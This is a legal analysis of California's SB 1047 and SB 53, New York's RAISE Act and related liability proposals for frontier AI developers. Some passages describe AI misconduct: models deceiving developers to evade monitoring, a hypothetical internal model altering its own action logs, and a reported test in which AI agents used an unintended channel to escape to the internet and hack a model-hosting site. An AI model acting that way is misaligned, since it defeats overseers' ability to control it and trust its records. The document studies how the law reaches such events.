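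Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that level, the sponsors meant the original developer to stay responsible for modified copies. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of every copy. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures, while about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough to start changing a model's behavior. Read literally, the final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap fine-tuning that people use to strip safeguards from open models. This was probably a drafting mistake, and the developer's safety plan still had to address such changes.

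The duties concerned "critical harm," which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did what would be a crime if a human did it, provided the crime was one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
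- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties," whereas SB 53 sets a number. The last item could have covered a loss of control that involved no recognizable crime, but it was the vaguest.

The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find it elsewhere. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a model that pieced together a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers would still be covered, because an ordinary person could not do the same. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

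### Duties before training and before release

Before training began, a developer needed cybersecurity suited to the risk, including the risk of theft by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. In deciding whether to shut a model down, the developer had to consider whether that would disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on it.

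Third, the bill required developers to write a safety framework, which it called a "safety and security protocol." The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, testing procedure and conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish it with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. The attorney general could demand the unredacted version.

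Unlike a pure disclosure law, SB 1047 also set a standard for the plan's content. It required the plan to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A plan that fell short would itself have been a violation.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

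Unlike most of the AI LEAD Act, SB 1047's ban on use would have covered models that were never sold. A company that kept a model in-house to write its own software would have been using it for more than evaluation. The ban would not have covered a model still being tested, but the developer would already have owed reasonable care to keep it from posing unreasonable risks. If the model broke out of a carelessly run test environment, that could have been a violation.

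The bill listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None was conclusive, so a developer that matched its competitors would have had a good argument, but a court could still have found the whole industry careless. Learned Hand did much the same in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) when he held tugboat owners at fault for lacking radios that few tugs carried.

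From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A chief technology officer or more senior executive would have had to sign an annual compliance statement, including an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would not prevent critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Reportable incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (its parameters) and a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

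The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off their access. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53 took up both subjects again, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted, but left out the duty of care.

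### What the attorney general could seek

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against any violation, whether or not it had hurt anyone. Civil penalties against developers for breaching their safety duties would have required a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol could therefore have faced a court order but normally not a fine. SB 53 is stricter because it lets the attorney general seek a fine for the failure to publish itself.

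Where penalties were available, they were large. The maximum was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion:

- first violation: 0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million;
- each later violation: 0.30 × $1 billion = $300 million.

Three violations could thus have cost a developer $700 million. The first alone could have cost $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum penalty. The bill did not explain how to count several breaches discovered together, such as poor security and a neglected protocol, so the penalty for a first offense might have exceeded $100 million.

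The maximum penalty depended on the size of the model, not the size of the harm. It was the same $100 million whether a first violation injured one person or thousands. The harm had to result from a violation of the bill, but it did not have to be a critical harm.

In a catastrophe, damages would have mattered more than penalties, because the bill did not cap them. The attorney general could have sought compensatory and punitive damages, and legal costs. It is less clear who would have received the damages. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June version provided for damages "to persons aggrieved," but the final text said only "monetary damages." Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund.

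SB 1047 gave victims no private right of action. If the attorney general had declined to sue over a cyberattack on a hospital, the hospital could not have sued under the bill. It could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, because the bill expressly preserved existing remedies. A violation of the bill might even have strengthened that claim, since California law can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent.

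SB 1047 also included two rules to stop companies from using contracts or corporate structure to avoid liability. It would have voided contract terms that waived liability under the bill, or that shifted it to customers in return for access to a model. And if a developer had placed a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, a court could have made affiliated companies pay the full amount. The court would first have had to find that the companies had purposely and unreasonably designed the structure to limit liability, and that the structure would frustrate recovery. This would not have helped against a startup that was unable to pay.

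### How the August 2024 amendments narrowed enforcement

Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more power to act before harm occurred. In the June version, remedies included an order to delete a model and its weights. The Assembly committee's summary described several remedies, such as a shutdown order, as limited to cases of harm or imminent risk, but it listed civil penalties separately. A new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications and advised the attorney general on possible violations.

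The AI developer Anthropic (2024) objected in a July letter that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred." Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying it to a product. Anthropic proposed that the state punish dishonesty about safety plans and act against imminent catastrophic risks. Developers would otherwise decide what their plans contained and be held responsible if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

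Wiener accepted part of this in mid-August. The amendments restricted civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, removed shutdown and deletion from the listed remedies, and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division. They gave some of the division's work to the state's Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The amended bill also based penalties on the cost of training compute, whereas the June version had used the cost of developing the model, excluding labor.

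Another amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." Under the old wording, a protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. A company might do everything a sensible developer would do and still be unable to give that assurance. The new standard depended more on the company's conduct. The amended bill still banned releasing an unreasonably risky model.

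Critics on the other side thought Wiener had given away too much. The final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat and injunctions for any violation, contrary to the claim in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm. Anthropic (2024) complained to Newsom about this remaining power on August 21, calling it "a vector for overreach."

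Calvin read the same power more narrowly, noting that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. This reading may understate the power. Since *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California courts have presumed that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a law specifically provides for injunctions and a public body will probably win its case. The attorney general clearly lost the power to fine a developer for careless testing before the danger became imminent. With the division gone, the office would also have had to find violations itself, using audits, incident reports and whistleblowers.

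### The arguments and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, OpenAI said that the bill created legal uncertainty and that the federal government should regulate AI, while Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted less innovation and investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Wiener's fellow Democrats on the House Science Committee (2024) welcomed the flexibility added by the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

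In a statement from his office after the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that codified what the largest companies had already promised. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, likewise described most of the requirements as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. These descriptions are fair for the protocol and the reports, but the companies' promises were voluntary, and a court could not previously have blocked a release because the state thought a company had broken them.

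The deeper disagreement was over who should be liable for misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that it should be the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every use. Anthropic replied that a laptop manufacturer is not to blame when a terrorist plans an attack on its laptop, since it has no realistic way to prevent that, but an AI developer can in principle train its model to refuse. This argument is persuasive for a model that stays on the developer's servers but weaker for one that anybody can download and retrain, which is why open-source developers were especially worried.

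In its August letter, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It also said that if companies only had to publish their safety plans, they could announce very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. Liability that depended on the quality of the plan would give them a stronger reason to write a good one.

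In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he rejected leaving the matter to Washington and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted AI experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

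Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and regretted that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was time to change the text. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, thought the bill's value was mostly symbolic by then, according to KQED.

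Newsom had a point that the bill could miss dangerous small models. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost requirement, as the Assembly committee had acknowledged. A dangerous model that cost less would not have been covered. But this was a reason to add to the bill, since the veto left small models no better regulated. Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting is less convincing for catastrophic harm. Biased or mistaken decisions matter more in a hospital than in a homework app, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous in either. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on a computing threshold.

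## What do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require?

SB 53, which Wiener wrote in the year after the veto, kept SB 1047's requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents but dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no such ban either. Both laws require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each developer decides most of what goes into its framework, but in both states the attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

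Much of the wording in the two laws is the same. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and New York used it as one. In early 2026, New York's legislature repealed the 2025 version of the RAISE Act and adopted most of SB 53's wording in its place. Some summaries still describe the 2025 version, which was much stricter.

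### What counts as a catastrophic risk and as an incident

New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" harm on that scale. Because the definition includes storage, a developer can create a catastrophic risk by keeping a model's weights on poorly protected servers, even if it never releases the model.

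Both laws exclude risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form without using a foundation model. This exclusion covers a recipe copied from a textbook but, as under SB 1047, probably not one that a model pieces together from scattered papers. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and losses in share value.

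A "critical safety incident" is the event that a developer must report. The term covers four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

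Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that could help design a virus, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. SB 1047 could have required a report of the theft itself. SB 53 was also broader at first, but late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

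An OpenAI test in July 2026, described in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), shows how much now depends on the deception item. The company was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off safeguards that would normally block such activity. The agents communicated through an unintended channel, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Unless somebody was physically injured or the harm reached the catastrophic threshold, only the deception item could apply. The statute doesn't settle two arguments OpenAI could make. The first is that using an unintended channel is not deception. The second is that, even if it was deception, the test was designed to bring out such behavior, though an official might answer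 that the test was meant to measure hacking and not escape.

### Which companies have duties

Both laws apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, but most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a rich parent company counts as large. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027.

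Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models have no duties under these laws, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model also seems to be exempt. The original training run counts toward the model's total computing power, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold for a frontier model.

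A frontier developer with too little revenue to count as large still has to publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that ignored these duties would be breaking the law, but neither statute sets a fine for doing so, because the penalty sections of both mention only large frontier developers.

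### A year under SB 53

SB 53 came into force on January 1, 2026. From that day, for example, a company that earned $2 billion in 2025 and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations must have a framework on its website.

The framework must cover ten subjects. Alder has to explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It also has to explain how it uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The remaining subjects are technical standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

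SB 53 requires Alder only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The law does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough. Alder could probably write that it uses no outside testers. Under SB 53, unlike SB 1047, a weak plan is lawful if it covers every subject and Alder follows it.

Suppose Alder's framework promises that independent biologists will test every new model before release, but Alder skips the test to beat a competitor to market. Alder has violated SB 53 even if the model is harmless, because the law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If Alder had never promised the test, releasing the model without one would have been legal. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, since each specific promise adds a way for the company to violate the law.

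Alder can also change its promises. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't have to announce it beforehand. Read literally, the law would let Alder drop the biologists' test on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that Alder had misled the public in the meantime, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

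Before or when Alder releases the model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact it. As a large developer, Alder must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Developers already publish much of this in system cards or model cards, which SB 53 accepts. If the assessments found a serious risk, Alder would have to disclose it in summary, but it could still release the model unless its own framework prevented that.

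Alder may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a right to see the full text on request, but SB 53 does not.

Alder also has a stronger, unreleased model that its engineers use to write code. That model needs no transparency report, because the duty applies only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Narayan argues that some of the most serious risks may arise at this stage, since AI companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. SB 53 does require Alder to send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk"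 from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that Alder sets.

This provision does not itself require Alder to assess the risks of internal use. The framework must explain Alder's approach to assessing and managing those risks, so any duty to run particular tests comes from what Alder writes there, and a company that promised few tests would have few results to summarize.

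### When something goes wrong at Alder

In June, Alder's engineers notice that the internal model may have altered the logs of its own actions during ordinary coding work, not a test. A week later they confirm it and conclude that the behavior makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They have now discovered a critical safety incident, which Alder must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Alder first judges for itself whether the risk has increased enough to qualify. If it decides that the altered logs were a minor fault, the office may never learn of them, although members of the public can also submit reports.

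If a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, SB 53 gives Alder only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The theft of model weights does not count as a critical safety incident until it has led to an injury. The 24-hour rule therefore seems not to require a warning right after a theft, when one might help most, though a sensible company would call the police anyway.

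The public will not see Alder's report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about incidents. Because there are only a handful of large developers, it may have to omit many details to keep them anonymous.

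In September, one of Alder's safety researchers believes that managers are hiding failed tests. SB 53 protects her because her job is to assess the risk of critical safety incidents. If she has reasonable cause to believe that Alder has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk has created "a specific and substantial danger" to the public, she may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists are not on that list. Alder may not punish her for making such a report or use a contract to prevent her from making one.

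As a large developer, Alder must also give her an anonymous way to raise the problem inside the company. It has to update her every month on its investigation and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any she accuses. If Alder fires her, she can sue. She has to prove that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the firing. Alder then has to show, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have fired her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary injunction, and a court can award her attorney's fees if she wins. This is the only private right of action in SB 53, so she can't sue under it over the failed tests themselves.

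An engineer at Alder whose work does not involve these risks would not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law would still protect him if he reported a violation to the government.

### What the attorney general can recover in California

Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, and only the attorney general can ask a court for them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The section does not explain how to count violations, so if Alder published its framework 30 days late, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or thirty.

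The penalty section does not provide for damages or for an injunction against a release. SB 53 leaves existing remedies, such as negligence suits, in place.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The bill would also have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to develop. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that this requirement was removed before passage. The enacted law requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't require an independent check of whether they follow their frameworks.

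### The final RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature would pass changes she had negotiated, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, passed the second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment moved the act's start date to January 1, 2027. The original, stricter text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law, so it seems to have been in force for about a week.

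The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 on the framework, the transparency report and the summaries of internal risk, with small changes in wording. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which makes it somewhat harder for Alder to cover outside testers in one sentence. If Alder wants to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months, New York's regulator has to agree to the schedule.

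New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. Under the RAISE Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to establish "a reasonable belief" that it did. California allows 15 days from discovery. Suppose that Alder's engineers found strong signs of the altered logs on June 1, 2027 and confirmed them on June 8. New York could argue that its report was due on June 4, while Alder could argue that it had until June 23 to report to California. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states.

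Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It must review developers' incident reports and can share them with other agencies, but the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. DIGIT's first annual report is due in 2028.

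DIGIT will also keep a register, which California does not have. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement names the company, its offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. DIGIT opened the registration website on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

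Registration resembles a license, but the Act does not let DIGIT refuse to register a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to register is also small. After a hearing, DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day ($365,000 for a full year), plus whatever the company owes toward the office's costs.

DIGIT's power to make rules could prove more important. It may adopt any regulations needed to carry out the Act, and it may consider new reporting or publication requirements. The Act's examples all concern disclosure: information after an incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. DIGIT could probably require developers to explain in detail how an incident happened, or close some of the gaps in what they report. A rule that required a particular safeguard or prohibited a release would be much easier for a company to challenge in court.

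For violations other than failing to register, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, one ground is that a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Act states that it creates no private right of action. It has no whistleblower rules of its own, so employees must rely on New York's general labor law.

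### What New York removed from the 2025 version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm," and required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have applied to Alder's in-house coding model. The 2026 amendment removed the ban and the safeguards requirement.

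Under the final text of the RAISE Act, a company's framework describes its procedures, and its transparency report summarizes the findings about a particular model. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) slightly overstates the requirement when it says that companies now only have to provide a warning about unsafe models in their safety plans.

The amendment also weakened enforcement. The 2025 version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction. A developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show officials its safety plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. None of this is in the final Act. For a developer that commits three violations, the maximum penalties would be:

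- 2025 RAISE Act: $10 million + $30 million + $30 million = $70 million;
- final RAISE Act: $1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million;
- SB 53: 3 × $1 million = $3 million.

Under SB 1047, the figure for a model with $1 billion of training compute would have been $700 million.

New York also narrowed the incidents developers must report, though it kept the 72-hour deadline. The 2025 version required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting without a user's request when the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test would have fitted that list much more easily than the current one.

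The amendment changed which companies have the heaviest duties. The 2025 version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. California's definitions replaced that test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A well-funded startup with a very powerful model and no sales would have had every duty under the old version, but now has to produce only the basic report and incident reports. The 2025 version also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs (distillation), but the final Act does not mention them.

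Some changes made the law stricter for developers. The 2025 version counted a harm as critical only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion of damage. The harm also had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct that would be a crime. The final Act lowers the casualty figure to more than 50 and adds evasion of control, which need not involve a crime. It also adds the summaries of internal risk, the register and DIGIT's power to make rules. New York now has a regulator that can ask for more information, but the state no longer has the power to stop a release.

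### The two statutes side by side

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final version) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same |
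| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Every two years |
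| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Private right of action | Only for whistleblowers | None |

Most of these duties concern disclosure: the framework, the transparency report, the internal summaries, the incident reports and New York's registration. The rule against false statements supports them. The main duty governing how a company behaves, and not just what it reveals, is to follow its framework. California also bans retaliation against whistleblowers. Neither state requires a particular test or safeguard, or sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

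California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT can each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule meets the state's reporting duty, though in New York it must still send DIGIT a copy of each report.

In September 2026 both governors began to consider stronger rules. Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 that told a state agency to implement recent AI laws faster, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). The order also asked experts to study independent audits and an emergency shutoff for AI models but required neither, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports. Three days later Hochul said that New York was exploring a shutoff too. SB 1047 would have required a shutoff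 and audits.

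## Which harms would each design reach?

The AI LEAD Act and the state statutes barely overlap. A suit under the AI LEAD Act requires an injured person, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only very large risks but can apply before anyone gets hurt. The four cases below test both designs, along with SB 1047 and the CLAIM Act draft. Each case assumes that all five measures are in force, with the RAISE Act in its final version, and that the developer has more than $500 million in revenue and a model above every size threshold. Victims could usually bring an ordinary tort suit as well.

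### A teenager harmed by a chatbot

A sixteen-year-old boy confides in a chatbot every night for two months. It encourages him to harm himself, and he survives with permanent injuries.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the boy's parents could sue on his behalf, and so could his state's attorney general or the U.S. Attorney General. They would have to prove one of the Act's four grounds, most likely that the chatbot lacked a reasonable safeguard or warning. If they won, the court could award damages and legal fees and order the developer to change the chatbot. Tracing the harm to one model is easy here, because the conversations are on his phone.

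Causation is harder to prove, because the developer would argue that the boy was already depressed and that he injured himself. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to protect the person from himself, as a psychiatric hospital does. The Act requires a "proximate cause" but does not define it, so judges would probably start from these older rules. The parents' best reply is that the design was defective because it risked encouraging self-harm, so the developer can hardly call the injury unforeseeable.

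The CLAIM Act draft probably would not help the boy. Wu describes it as a bill for third parties harmed by AI agents. The boy was the chatbot's user, and the chatbot only talked to him. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft more broadly, as helping anyone harmed by emerging AI systems, which would include him. But the title of Representative Trahan's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to harms caused by developers' "agents."

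SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not reach this case, because their duties concern catastrophes. SB 1047 allowed penalties for a violation that injured a single person, but a developer's neglect of its safeguards against bioweapons would not have caused this injury. A separate 2025 California law, SB 243, addresses chatbots and children and lets injured users of companion chatbots sue.

### A criminal who makes a pathogen that kills 200 people

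A man with a year of college biology uses a chatbot to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. The chatbot gave him expert-level help that he could not have found in public sources.

The victims' families could sue the developer under the AI LEAD Act, individually or as a class, and attorneys general could sue for damages on their behalf. The families could also sue the man as a deployer, since deployers are liable for intentional misuse, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. He is unlikely to have the money, so the families would mainly pursue the developer. They would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the deaths.

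The families first have to find out which model he used. If he had an account with the developer, its servers may hold his conversations, and a court can order the company to produce them. If he downloaded an open-weight model and destroyed his computer, there may be no record. He may also have consulted three chatbots and several textbooks, and each developer would then argue that he could have managed without its product.

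Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for plaintiffs who cannot show which company's product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share. A judge would have less reason to divide liability this way among AI developers, because the pills all followed the same formula, while AI models provide different information and refuse different requests. The AI LEAD Act has no rule of this kind.

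Even when the model is known, the families must show that he would probably have failed without it. Imagine a trial in which 4 percent of novices complete a comparable but harmless laboratory task using textbooks and a search engine, and 10 percent complete it with the model's help. If everyone who succeeds unaided would also succeed with the model, the share of successes that depended on the model is

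(10 − 4) / 10 = 60 percent.

That would meet the more-likely-than-not standard. If 6 percent succeeded unaided, the share would fall to 40 percent and the families would lose on this evidence. Some courts apply the same reasoning to drugs and chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. For a pathogen, the evidence would be thin because nobody can ethically run the real experiment.

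The man's own crime is the next obstacle. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a suit against makers of the type of fertilizer used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The plaintiff argued that an additive would have made the fertilizer less explosive, but the court held that the bombers' acts had broken the chain of causation. In 2003, in litigation over the September 11 attacks, a federal judge allowed a claim that Boeing should have built cockpit doors that hijackers could not easily get through. The judge considered a hijacking a foreseeable danger of a weak door.

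A chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers looks more like the cockpit door. Developers test their models for help with biological weapons and train them to refuse it, so they foresee the misuse. The AI LEAD Act also covers foreseeable misuse, which helps the families, though they would still have to prove proximate cause. If the man had downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards himself, the developer could more plausibly compare itself to the fertilizer makers.

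The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill that would remove one of these obstacles, the need to prove a defect, which the group calls "a significant hurdle." The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm caused by their models. But because the harm must still be "caused by" the model, the families would face the same arguments about textbooks, other chatbots and the man's own choice.

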